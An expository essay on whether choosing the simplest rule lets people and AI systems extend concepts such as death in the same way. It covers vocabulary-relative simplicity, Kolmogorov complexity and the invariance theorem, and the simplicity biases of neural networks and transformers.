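# Simplicity in an AI's learned ontology and in human concepts

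## What it means to extend a concept by choosing the simplest rule

People and machine learning systems learn most of their concepts from examples, and eventually they meet a case unlike any of those examples. One old proposal, a version of Occam's razor, is to apply the simplest rule that agrees with all the examples so far. The proposal interests researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because a system that pursues goals written in human words will meet situations that nobody considered when choosing those words.

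Doctors and courts had to extend the concept of death within living memory. Traditionally, a doctor could pronounce a person dead after finding no response, breath or pulse for some minutes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* explains, these signs occurred together because destruction of the brain soon stopped the breathing and then the heart, and when the heart stopped, the brain was soon destroyed. Mechanical ventilation changed this in the 1950s. A patient whose brain had irreversibly stopped working could now still have a pulse, and the earlier use of "dead" and "alive" didn't settle which word applied. At least four rules fit the old cases but disagree on new ones.

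| Patient's condition, assumed irreversible | Dead when circulation and breathing cease | Dead when the entire brain ceases to function | Dead when the brainstem ceases to function | Dead when the capacity for consciousness is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pulse, no breath, no brain function | dead | dead | dead | dead |
| No brain function; a ventilator keeps the blood circulating | alive | dead | dead | dead |
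| On a ventilator; no brain function except that the hypothalamus still regulates a hormone | alive | alive | dead | dead |
| No awareness; the brainstem works and the patient breathes unaided | alive | alive | alive | dead |

Defenders of the whole-brain rule would dispute one cell, since some of them class the hormone regulation as "activity" rather than a function. Countries also use different rules. The American legal standard accepts loss of circulation and breathing or loss of all brain function, whichever comes first, while British medicine has used the brainstem rule since the 1970s. No country has adopted the consciousness rule. Jahi McMath was declared legally dead twice, in 2013 under California law on neurological grounds and in 2018 under New Jersey law on circulatory grounds.

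*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes a machine in the same position, a hypothetical police AI that has learned the older concept of death, in which a person is dead when their heart stops. The AI arrests heart transplant surgeons because their patients' hearts stop, even though the patients are up again soon afterwards. It makes these arrests even though its rule fits all of its examples.

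The *extension* of a concept is the set of all cases, seen and unseen, to which it applies. The four columns of the table are different extensions that agree on the first row. An agent's *ontology* is the set of objects, properties and variables it uses to model the world. A medieval physician's ontology included pulse and breath but not the hormones of the hypothalamus. A *vocabulary* is the set of primitive features someone uses to write a rule and measure its complexity. Two neurologists can share an ontology but use different vocabularies if one treats "brainstem function" as a single feature and the other lists each reflex separately.

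### Counting the concepts that fit

Suppose four yes-or-no attributes describe a patient: whether blood circulates, whether the patient breathes unaided, whether the brainstem works, and whether the capacity for consciousness remains. These give 2^4 = 16 kinds of patient. A concept such as "alive" either includes or excludes each kind, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible concepts. In general, n attributes give 2^n kinds of object and 2^(2^n) concepts.

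Suppose, for simplicity, that every patient on record before the ventilator either had all four attributes and was labelled "alive", or had none and was labelled "dead". Those labels settle two of the sixteen combinations of attributes and leave fourteen open, so 2^14 = 16,384 concepts agree with the records. Unaided breathing depends on the brainstem, so four of the sixteen combinations cannot occur, but that still leaves ten open combinations and 1,024 concepts.

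More labels rule out more concepts, but those that remain still split evenly on every unlabelled kind. When eight of the sixteen kinds are labelled, 2^8 = 256 concepts fit the labels. For each of the eight unlabelled kinds, 128 of these concepts include it and 128 exclude it. A ninth label reduces the number of concepts to 128, which split 64 to 64 on each of the seven remaining kinds. The even split continues until all sixteen kinds are labelled, when there is nothing left to predict.

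*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general form of this count. If there are N possible inputs and k possible labels, and a learner has seen the labels of m inputs, then k^(N−m) functions fit the data. For any unseen input, exactly k^(N−m−1) of these functions assign it any given label. So a statistician who starts by treating all functions as equally likely will still give each label on an unseen input a probability of 1/k, however much data they have seen. Results like this are called No Free Lunch theorems.

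Their worked example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18. A function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and the task is to predict where it sends 0. Nearly everyone says 0, guessing that f(x) = x. But x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, also fits the three observations and sends 0 to 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit, with some 15 quintillion for each possible value of f(0). Restricting the choice to a small family of rules doesn't settle the answer either. The straight lines form a family of 361 functions on these numbers, but so do the cubics that begin x³ − 4x², which include the odd-looking rule and exclude f(x) = x. Choosing the lines over the cubics therefore requires a reason beyond the three observations.

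Ebtekar and colleagues show that earlier experience cannot be the whole source of a preference for one rule over another. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each wired at random with one function on the nineteen numbers, and a daily test that kills every creature that answers wrong. After three days, all the survivors handle 4, 8 and 11 correctly. On the fourth day a new number comes up and only one creature in nineteen survives, the rate expected by chance. Selection does not improve the population's answers on untested numbers because the population had no initial bias toward any function. In real evolution, they note, functions that simple circuits can compute would turn up more often than others from the start.

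*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the data. A learner without any cannot extend a concept at all. In *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, Yudkowsky (2008) concludes that learning is "nearly all inductive bias". He uses a textbook format in which a rule can only require a particular value of an attribute or leave the attribute open. With four yes-or-no attributes, the format can express 82 of the 65,536 possible concepts (81 templates, plus the concept that nothing falls under), and this fraction shrinks quickly as attributes are added. Forty such attributes make over a trillion kinds of object. A learner open to every concept would have to see all of them, whereas a learner confined to the format could find its rule from about 64 well-spread examples, provided the format can express that rule.

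The proviso is a real limitation, because no template in the format can express the American standard for death, which joins two conditions with an "or" when put into the four attributes above. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that, in general, a simpler class of rules protects a learner from fitting chance patterns in its data but usually requires stronger assumptions, and that its best rule may be worse than the best rule in a richer class.

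Few of the 65,536 concepts would be useful to anyone. An extension is *gerrymandered* relative to a vocabulary when stating it in that vocabulary takes a long, patchwork rule. For example, "alive" could cover patients with a pulse, except those who breathe unaided and are unconscious, plus those with only a working brainstem, and so on. Yudkowsky objects that nobody can infer anything from such boundaries. We guess that hemlock will kill Socrates because he falls inside a simple boundary around human beings. If the boundary were instead a list of exact bodily specifications, one for each person already known to be vulnerable, he would match none of them, and we would have no basis for the guess.

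### Splintering and extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher and co-author of *Concept Extrapolation*, calls what happened to the concept of death in the 1950s *model splintering*, which means that features valid in one model of the world break down in the next. He calls extending a concept to the new model *concept extrapolation*, and Franklin and colleagues add that the extension should preserve as much of the old meaning as possible. They argue that human concepts, except mathematical ones, refer to bundles of correlated features. While the features stay correlated, any one of them can stand in for the whole bundle. When the correlation fails, people discover that they never specified which feature they meant.

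Armstrong counts even very small changes as splintering. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview with host Daniel Filan, he describes a continuum from repainting a car, which plainly leaves it a car, to a change of ontology. Some concepts have a single successor even after a large change. He thinks this was true of inertial mass when relativity replaced Newtonian physics. Temperature has at least two successors: the quantity in physics that relates energy to entropy, and the sensation of heat and cold that neuroscience studies. He warns against relying on the clear-cut cases from physics, since physicists may have dropped rival successors.

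Unlabelled examples can reduce the number of features that a label might refer to. Armstrong's example is a set of images in which one handwritten digit sits above another. Images with two zeros are labelled "zero", and images with two ones are labelled "one". People see two candidate features, the upper digit and the lower. A program could use hundreds, since each curve of each digit predicts the label perfectly. If it then sees many unlabelled images with a zero above a one, it has reason to treat the upper and lower digits as separate features and to stop considering individual curves. But it still can't tell from those images which digit the label referred to. Similarly, people could learn from ventilator wards which signs of death can occur separately, but not which of those signs mattered.

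### The case for simplicity

The simplest rule now looks like a sensible choice. The usual measure of simplicity is *description length*, the number of bits in the shortest statement of a rule in a given vocabulary, and the criterion is to adopt the rule with the smallest description length among those that fit. Armstrong lists a "simplicity-based" method as one option, alongside asking people for feedback and working from their preferences about how their own preferences should change. He adds that nobody yet knows which option will work.

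Choosing the simplest rule is attractive in practice because it gives an answer in situations no one foresaw, without a supervisor on hand. It also rules out gerrymandered extensions in bulk, because few concepts can have short descriptions. There are only 255 strings of fewer than eight bits, and each can state at most one rule, so at most 255 of the 65,536 concepts on four attributes, under 0.4 per cent, can have a description that short. This limit holds for any vocabulary, although the vocabulary affects which concepts get the short descriptions. A preference for short rules is therefore a bias strong enough to make learning from few examples possible.

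It also deals with a worry that Filan raises. If someone wants a high bank balance, every past instance of that wish also fits the rule "high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and low from then on". New records of this sort occur daily, so an extrapolator that took every such rule seriously could never act. Armstrong replies that it should ignore such flips unless something in the person's behaviour hints at one. Counting bits leads to much the same result, at least in an ordinary vocabulary, because the clause about the blockchain makes the rule longer and explains nothing.

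But the rules people actually argue over are seldom so silly. With the four attributes and the two kinds of patient known before ventilators, fifteen of the 82 concepts in Yudkowsky's format fit both labels. The four shortest each use a single attribute: a patient is alive while the blood circulates, while breathing unaided, while the brainstem works, or while the capacity for consciousness remains. If each attribute takes the same number of bits, these four rules are equally simple. Three resemble positions that physicians or philosophers defend, but the breathing rule would count conscious patients on ventilators as dead.

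Sometimes one rule is clearly the simplest but is not the intended one. Franklin and colleagues describe a classifier that must separate pictures of wolves on snow from pictures of foxes on grass, and that may well learn to separate white from green, the simplest difference in the data. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports an experiment in which Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The model did this reliably, but it relied partly on actors' names that happened to go with good or bad reviews, and swapping in a name with the opposite association often flipped the result. The experiment did not measure whether a rule based on names was simpler than one based on sentiment, but it does show a trained system extending a concept in a way that its trainers did not intend and that its accuracy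 gave them no reason to suspect.

Armstrong concedes that if an AI is trained to bring about happiness, with videos of happy people as the examples, the rule that fits best is about videos. A rule about actual people being happy is less simple or fits less well. He believes the difference is small, and that an AI with a good model of the world would find this rule far sooner than one about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter, so ruling out the videos might be enough to lead the AI to it. He says he has not proved this.

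Simplicity is a bias, though none of this makes it worse than the alternatives, since every learner needs one. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) rightly calls the preference for simple models in modern machine learning a substantive assumption about which models are good. For a machine that extends human concepts, that assumption has to include the claim that what is simple for the machine is also simple for the people whose concepts they are.

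There is some reason to doubt that people and AI systems would find the same rule simplest. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compared the rules that people and AI models gave for visual puzzles they had answered correctly. People's rules more often referred to objects, and the models' rules more often referred to grid cells, rows and columns. The comparison is rough, because about 19 per cent of the human rules for correct answers were unclear or otherwise unusable. But with a difference like this, people and AI systems could agree on all the examples and still disagree on the next case. How far does a difference in ontology undermine simplicity as a way of extending concepts that people and AI systems could share? If the two came to represent the world in similar ways, would they agree on which rule is simplest?

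## Why simplicity depends on the vocabulary in which it is measured

With only two yes-or-no features each, a person and a machine can choose different rules from the same examples, even when both choose the simplest rule that fits. Suppose a staircase has a lamp and a switch at each end, and the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. Let *a* mean that the upstairs switch is up, *b* that the downstairs switch is up, and *d* that the lamp is on. Then *d* = *a* XOR *b*, where XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. The person's primitive features are *a* and *b*. The machine has a camera pointed at the upstairs switch and the lamp, so its primitives are *a* and *d*.

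A teacher now gives them both a new word by labelling some cases. In every labelled case the upstairs switch is down (*a* = 0), so the lamp is on exactly when the downstairs switch is up. The labels therefore fit both *b* and *d* as the word's meaning, but *b* and *d* differ whenever the upstairs switch is up. Two other rules also fit the labels.

| Rule | Answer when only the upstairs switch is up | Answer when both switches are up | Literals needed with *a* and *b* | Literals needed with *a* and *d* |
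|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | no | yes | 1 | 4 |
| *d* | yes | no | 4 | 1 |
| *b* and not *a* | no | no | 2 | 2 |
| *a* or *b* | yes | yes | 2 | 2 |

A literal is one occurrence of a feature or of its negation. Using only "and", "or" and "not", the person needs four literals to express *d* as (*a* and not *b*) or (*b* and not *a*). The machine needs four to express *b*, because *b* = *a* XOR *d*. Each literal takes 2 bits, one to pick the feature and one to mark whether it is negated. If we ignore the connectives, the person needs 2 bits for *b* and 8 for *d*, while the machine needs 8 for *b* and 2 for *d*.

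A common way to turn lengths into preferences is to give each rule a prior (its probability before any data are seen) proportional to 2^(−length), so that each extra bit halves it. The person's odds are then 2^(−2) to 2^(−8), or 64 to 1, in favour of *b*, and the machine's are 64 to 1 in favour of *d*. Over the four rules that fit, the person gives *b* a probability of 64/97, about 66 per cent, and *d* about 1 per cent. If both switches are up, the probability that the word applies is 82 per cent for the person and 18 per cent for the machine. Adding XOR to the list of connectives would shorten the long rules to two literals and reduce the odds to 4 to 1, but the person and the machine would still give the highest probability to different rules.

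*d* is no more a compound than *b* is. *d* can be defined from *a* and *b*, and *b* can be defined from *a* and *d* in the same way, so anyone who knows the values of one pair can work out the other. The example has the structure of Nelson Goodman's "grue" (green if already observed, blue if not), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* gives as the traditional illustration of how simplicity varies with language.

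The definitions of death show the same effect. The brainstem rule for "alive" was as simple as the circulation rule when each took one attribute, but it is more complex for a neurologist who lists five brainstem reflexes separately and so needs five features. The encyclopedia also reports the philosopher Elliott Sober's example from psychology. The theory that people are ultimately selfish posits fewer kinds of basic desire than its rival but more beliefs about causes, so which is simpler depends on what one counts.

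### Kolmogorov complexity and the invariance theorem

One way to try to avoid this dependence on vocabulary is to measure rules in a language rich enough to define any feature. The standard choice is the language of a universal machine, a computer that can simulate every other computer. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits x on a universal machine U, written K_U(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x and halt. For a concept, x could list whether the concept applies to each kind of case. No program can calculate K_U(x) for every x, but *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) explains that searching through all programs in parallel gives upper bounds that improve over time.

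The choice of machine still matters, but the *invariance theorem* limits how much. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c_UV such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c_UV.

The constant is essentially the length of an interpreter. To run a Python program on a machine that runs only Lisp, a programmer supplies a Python interpreter written in Lisp, followed by the program. The interpreter's length is the same whatever the program does. In *Law without law* (2017), the interpreter for any machine T is a fixed string x_T such that T(p) = U(x_T p) for every program p. U and V can each imitate the other with such a string, and the constant is the length of the longer one.

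In the staircase example, the interpreter is a definition. The machine can define *b* once, using 8 bits, and then use it as freely as the person does. A rule that mentions *b* twenty times takes 40 bits for the person and 48 for the machine, ignoring the bits needed to name the new feature. The extra 8 bits hardly matter in a long rule, which is why specialists tend not to worry about the choice of machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that researchers in algorithmic information theory, the field that studies Kolmogorov complexity, treat the choice as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, results of this kind at least partially answer the charge that simplicity is relative to language.

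They do not answer it here, because a choice between two rules depends on the difference between their lengths, which may be smaller than the constant. Switching machines can change this difference by up to twice c_UV. In the person's vocabulary *b* is 6 bits shorter than *d*, and in the machine's it is 6 bits longer. That change of 12 bits is well within the 16 that an 8-bit definition in each direction allows. A constant of only 20 bits would let the odds between two rules shift by a factor of 2^40, about a trillion. So no theorem that holds for every universal machine can favour either *b* or *d*.

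Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help either. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two rules by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to each new label. While the upstairs switch is down, *b* and *d* predict every label equally well, so the ratio is always 1. After a million such labels, the person's odds are still 64 to 1 for *b* and the machine's are still 64 to 1 for *d*. In *The Relativity of Induction*, Muhlstein (2020) argues more generally that, for any finite set of hypotheses that fit some finite data, one can choose a language that puts them in any order of length. He grants that some of his results are informal, but this one needs little more than the freedom to assign short programs to whichever hypotheses one chooses.

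Some theorems also show that learners who start from different universal machines converge, as they see more data, in their predictions about further data from the same source. The person and the machine have already converged in this sense, since both predict every label correctly while the upstairs switch is down.

An agent that chooses its own cases can stay in this position forever. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, an idealised agent that weights every computable environment by its simplicity and acts to maximise expected reward. For any computable policy, they construct a universal machine on which one environment is very simple. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after a single departure. The agent therefore follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward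 from doing so. While it follows the policy, it can't distinguish this environment from the ordinary one, so the environment's weight never falls. In one example, the agent gets a point for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets every third bit right. AIXI follows the policy and does worse than random guessing.

Labels from the disputed region, however, would quickly settle what the word means. Suppose it means *b*. The machine divides its belief into 97 equal shares among the four rules that fit: 64 on *d*, 16 on each of the two middling rules and one on *b*. It answers each new case with the majority of the shares. Each mistake eliminates at least half the remaining shares but never the one on *b*, so the machine can make at most six mistakes, and here it makes no more than two. With both switches up, it answers no and the teacher corrects it, which eliminates *d* and "*b*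 and not *a*". With only the upstairs switch up, it then answers yes, and the second correction leaves only *b*.

The same halving argument gives the general bound, cited by Leike and Hutter, that a learner that weights programs by 2^(−length) makes at most K(x) errors in predicting a deterministic sequence x. Together with the invariance theorem, this means that starting with the wrong vocabulary raises the maximum number of errors by no more than c_UV. That is reassuring for a system whose users correct it at every turn. But the bound counts mistakes without considering how serious they are. Twenty extra mistakes would matter little in sorting holiday photographs but would be terrible in deciding which patients are dead. As Leike and Hutter point out, the bound is also uninformative for a machine on which every program is longer than the number of predictions to be made.

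### From different vocabularies to different concepts

The staircase example suggests a general argument with four premises.

1. Among the rules that fit the labelled cases, the learner adopts the simplest, and that rule fixes the concept's extension.
2. Which rule is simplest depends on the vocabulary.
3. The AI's vocabulary differs from ours.
4. The labelled cases leave open at least two rules that the two vocabularies rank in opposite orders.

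If all four hold and the disputed rules are at the top of the two rankings, people and the AI can apply the same criterion correctly and still form different concepts.

Bennett (2023) argues in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* that a learner should choose the *weakest* hypothesis that fits the data, meaning the one that rules out least, rather than the simplest. For example, "all things are blue crabs" is short but rules out a great deal. In his formal example, there are six possible complete descriptions of a situation, and two hypotheses fit the data. One requires a single feature, which appears in two of the six descriptions. The other requires a pair of features, which appear together in four, so it is weaker despite being longer. Bennett argues that if all tasks are equally likely, a learner that has seen only part of a larger task has the best chance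 of being right on the whole task if it chooses the weakest hypothesis.

Bennett also compared the two criteria on binary arithmetic. A program saw some of the sixteen correct sums or products of two-bit numbers and had to recover the whole table. With 14 examples, the weakest hypothesis recovered the addition table in 68 per cent of trials and the shortest in 24 per cent. For multiplication the figures were 46 and 21 per cent. Bennett's headline figure is that weakness succeeded between 1.1 and 5 times as often, but both ends of that range come from runs with only six examples, where neither criterion did well. In those runs, the weakest and shortest hypotheses succeeded in 11 and 10 per cent of trials for addition, and 5 and 1 per cent for multiplication. The results with more examples are better evidence, though they concern two small tasks.

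Bennett's criterion would not make the person and the machine agree. Each rule in the staircase table gives exactly one answer for each of the four positions of the switches, so each allows four of the eight combinations of position and answer. By this count, which only roughly approximates Bennett's, all four rules are equally weak. A weaker hypothesis also fits: when the upstairs switch is down, the word applies if and only if *b* is true, and when that switch is up, either answer may be correct. This hypothesis allows six combinations, but it does not settle the disputed cases. If the language cannot express it, the outcome depends on what the language can express. Bennett defines weakness by counting statements in a chosen vocabulary, and he acknowledges that future work could look for vocabularies suited to particular kinds of task. His objection therefore gives a reason to doubt that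 the shortest rule is the most accurate, but it does not remove the dependence on vocabulary.

In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) give a more modest defence of choosing simple rules. They defend simplicity as a practical way to organise a search, and deny that it makes a hypothesis more likely to be true. They quote Judea Pearl (1978) that "[n]o logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". A learner that knows nothing about its target can start with the shortest rules and work upwards until one fits, since no rule is shorter than zero bits. It could not start with the longest rules, because there may be no longest rule. But any other whole-number scale with a lowest value would also work in principle, and the order of the search still depends on how one encodes the rules. On this defence, the person and the machine both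 have a sensible way to search, but they start with different rules.

### The search for a privileged machine

The dependence on vocabulary would matter less if one universal machine were the right one to use. Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, shows how much can depend on the choice. On an ordinary machine, a string s that records a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than a million bits. A second machine could print s when its input is the single bit 0, and run whatever follows an initial 1 as a program for the ordinary machine. This second machine is also universal, because it can run every program the ordinary machine can, with one extra bit of input. But on it, s has a one-bit description and is among the simplest strings. Random input produces s with a probability above one half, compared with about 2^(−1,000,000) on the ordinary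 machine.

The second machine looks contrived, and Müller tried to define that impression mathematically. He noticed that it can imitate the ordinary machine with one bit, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it. Unnatural machines might generally be harder to imitate, so he studied a random walk among universal machines. Each step gives the current machine a random bit, chosen only from bits that leave it universal, and moves to whichever machine it now behaves as. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine is.

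The walk does not settle in general. Müller constructed a sequence of machines, each very likely to turn into the next, which is a slightly modified copy of it. A walk that starts at the first machine has about a 29 per cent chance of following the sequence forever. He compares this to a computer virus. The walk does settle when restricted to some sets of machines, but then one has to choose the set.

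Müller also gives a reason to expect other attempts to fail. Suppose someone describes the states of a box of gas with strings and measures the complexity of each string. They could list the particles' positions before their velocities, or the other way round. Each encoding is a renaming of the other, and the same state can receive a different complexity under each. The mathematics of computation doesn't make either encoding the correct one. The staircase example is a renaming of this kind: going from *a* and *b* to *a* and *d* leaves the two states with the upstairs switch down as they were and swaps the other two. Any measure that ranks *b* as simpler than *d* will rank *d* as simpler than *b* after the swap. Müller proves that his own method fails, but his claim that every such attempt must fail is an argument from this symmetry. The argument is persuasive against any method that uses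 only facts about computation.

Other proposals have the same problem. One would require that the chosen machine and some reference machine each have a short interpreter for the other. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. Their figures suggest that it would not exclude bad machines either. If the threat of zero reward holds unless expected reward falls below one in a thousand, the bad machine can run the good one with 10 extra bits. The number of extra bits in the other direction depends mainly on the length of the policy's description, which is very short for "always do the same thing".

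*Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) describes a way to estimate the complexity of short strings, for which the choice of machine matters most, without picking any single machine. The method samples the space of all Turing machines (simple abstract computers) and counts how often they print each string. The paper calls the result objective, but sampling requires a convention for listing the machines and reading their output, and Müller's renaming argument applies to that convention too.

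*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing an encoding scheme for the machines it simulates, and suggests that it is easier to argue for a natural encoding than for a natural machine. Even if this is true, two agents with different primitives may each find their own encoding natural.

Philosophers have also questioned whether long-run guarantees can make up for the lack of a privileged machine. Keinath-Esmail and Louis summarise two criticisms. Sterkenburg (2016) argues that attempts to justify Occam's razor through such guarantees rely on a hidden assumption of effectiveness, roughly that the patterns worth predicting are ones a computer could generate. Neth (2023) finds a conflict between two common replies to critics. Defenders reply to the complaint that predictions depend on language by saying that the predictions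 converge in the long run, but this holds for an ideal predictor that no computer can run. When critics object to this, defenders reply that computers can approximate the ideal predictor, but different approximations need not converge. A real AI system would be at best an approximation, so the ideal predictor's guarantee does not apply to it.

Some vocabularies are still better than others for a given purpose. Muhlstein argues that no language is simplest in itself, because whichever one we start from, every other needs an interpreter and so looks more complex. He says people rarely notice this because evolution, culture and science have given them similar starting assumptions, which have long been tested against the same world. This suggests a better case for privileging one vocabulary than any from mathematics. If the aim is to extend human concepts as people would, human vocabulary is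 the right one because the concepts are human, even if it is no simpler or more accurate than a machine's. The AI therefore has to know or share that vocabulary, which it won't gain by choosing the rule that is simplest by its own standard.

### When a difference in vocabulary matters

Different vocabularies do not always lead to different choices. There are only three ways to divide the four states of the staircase into equal halves, and they correspond to *a*, *b* and *d*. Any two are enough to identify the state. With *a* and *b* as primitives, the simplest rule that fits is *b*, and with *a* and *d* it is *d*. With *b* and *d*, or with all three features, the two rules tie at one literal each. A machine that used "the downstairs switch is down" in place of *b* would have a different vocabulary from the person but choose the same rule, because a feature and its negation each count as one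 literal.

So the argument works only if the difference between the two vocabularies changes which rule is simplest, and if the labels are consistent with both rules. The labels for "dead" were consistent with both until ventilators came into use. There may be much less left to dispute about concepts that people have already applied to varied and unusual cases.

Description length may also be the wrong thing to compare in a real learner, which has to find a rule before it can adopt it. Keinath-Esmail and Louis give an example from logic in which the hidden rule consists of several "and" clauses joined by "or". Finding a rule of that form that fits the examples can be as hard as deciding whether a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match, a problem for which nobody knows a fast general method. Every such rule can also be written as "or" clauses joined by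 "and", and there is a fast method for finding a rule in that form. A trained system may therefore favour a rule because its training procedure can reach it easily, whether or not the rule is the shortest in the system's vocabulary.

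## What a trained network finds simple

A neural network learns its own concepts, called *features*, without anyone choosing them. The network is a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that lower a measure of error, the *loss*, until the outputs match the labels. People use "simplicity" for two properties of such a system. *Architectural simplicity* concerns the network before it has learned anything, when its design and training procedure already make some functions much more likely than others. *Learned simplicity* concerns a network that already has features, and a new rule is simple in this sense if the network can add it to those features with little change. A language model that has read millions of pages has features for hospitals and heartbeats, so learned simplicity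 probably has the most influence on how it applies the word "dead" to new cases, though architectural simplicity affected which features it learned.

### Before training

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured architectural simplicity using networks that take seven bits as input and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3 × 10^38. The team drew the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced. To estimate a function's complexity K, they listed its 128 outputs in a fixed order and measured how far the list could be compressed.

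A function of complexity K had a probability roughly proportional to 2^(−K). The person and the machine on the staircase used the same prior, but here it came from the network's design. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so each added bit doubles the number of functions and halves the probability of each. Random weights therefore produce functions of each complexity about equally often. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), functions of 120 bits would together be about a thousand times as likely as functions of 20 bits.

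The team then tested whether the bias toward simple functions explained how trained networks generalize. They weakened it by using larger initial weights, which make complex functions more common in this type of network. They trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks labeled all 64 correctly, then tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training labels. When the target function was simple, the strongly biased networks made far fewer errors, while the weakly biased ones typically learned functions more complex than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets. Networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs showed a similar pattern, although those problems are too large for the full calculation.

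This is good evidence that networks have a version of Occam's razor, but it doesn't show that their razor would choose between two short rules as ours does. The bias spans dozens of orders of magnitude, while the rival definitions of death differ by a few bits. The inequality behind the result also limits only how probable a complex function can be, and doesn't make every simple function probable. Mingard and colleagues add that training introduces its own biases, which probably matter a good deal in large language models.

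### Parity

The parity of a string of bits is odd if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and even otherwise. The staircase lamp shows the parity of two switches. The rule is short both in English and as a program. A program can list the parities of all 128 seven-bit strings, taken in numerical order, by starting with 0 (even) and seven times appending a copy of the list so far with every digit flipped.

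Yet the transformer, the design behind most current language models, learns parity badly on long strings. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, learn it easily and also get strings right that are longer than those they trained on. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, traced the difference to *average sensitivity*, the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. For strings of 100 bits, it is 100 for parity, about 8 for a majority vote and 1 for the rule "report the first bit".

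"Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?" (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that if a transformer's output is very sensitive to its input, it must also be very sensitive to its weights. Suppose a transformer computes parity perfectly, with outputs of −1 and +1, and all its weights are then shifted slightly in a random direction. On long enough strings, the expected squared change in its output is about 1, provided the network is wide compared with its depth. That is the same error as always answering 0. Nearly all the settings close to weights that compute parity therefore compute something else. The theorem doesn't imply this for a majority vote, because its average sensitivity grows only with the square root of the string's length.

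Their experiments agreed with this. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, ten times for each rule and length. For parity, the damage from small changes in the weights rose steadily with string length. For majority and the first bit, it was orders of magnitude smaller and barely rose. Transformers also showed the bias when trained on only 128 to 512 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, labelled by a random function. They filled in the missing labels with a function less sensitive than the true one.

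The theorem describes the limit of very long strings and the arrangement of good weights, so it does not prove that training must fail. Transformers can represent parity, but training seldom finds the weights that do so. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that one layer is never enough, but constructs a four-layer transformer that computes parity under realistic assumptions.

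Parity becomes easy when the transformer can write down intermediate results. It can go through the string and record the running parity, which depends only on the previous result and one new bit. Hahn and Rofin found that the weights were no longer fragile when the transformer worked this way, even at lengths of around 300. Language models that write out their reasoning can do the same, so current systems can compute parity. But the rule is harder for a transformer that must answer at once than for one that answers in steps, even though its English description is the same length in both cases.

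The bias towards simple rules can also be so strong that it hinders learning. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) builds on a finding that transformers have such an extreme bias on Boolean rules with few relevant bits that they fail to learn from some specially constructed noisy data sets.

### A language for transformers

A programming language might be a better guide than English to what is simple for a transformer. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, used RASP, a programming language whose commands match the operations of a transformer. Their restricted version, RASP-L, leaves out commands that they expected transformers to have trouble learning. A RASP-L program can transform every position in a sequence at once, or let each position gather information from earlier ones. It can't loop, and the only arithmetic it can do on position numbers is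 to compare two of them or add or subtract 1.

They conjecture that a transformer that has mastered its training examples will probably handle longer ones under three conditions. A single transformer must be able to represent the correct rule at every length, the rule must have a short RASP-L program, and the examples must be varied enough that no shorter program also fits them. They also suggest a stronger model, in which transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits. This matches the proposal to choose the simplest rule, with simplicity measured in a language designed for transformers.

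Zhou and colleagues tested transformers on seven tasks. Four had short programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a sequence of distinct symbols. On all four, the models did well on inputs longer than those in training. Models trained to count over sequences of at least 60 numbers were nearly perfect on sequences of up to 150. The models failed on longer inputs in the other three tasks, which were addition, parity and copying a sequence with repeated symbols. On addition and parity, they did no better than chance once an input was five symbols longer than any in training.

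The two copying tasks show how much this ordering can differ from ours. Most people would regard copying "a c d b" and copying "a b a a b" as the same task. But when every symbol is distinct, the transformer can find its last written symbol in the original and write the symbol that follows it. When symbols repeat, this no longer works, and the transformer has to keep track of positions.

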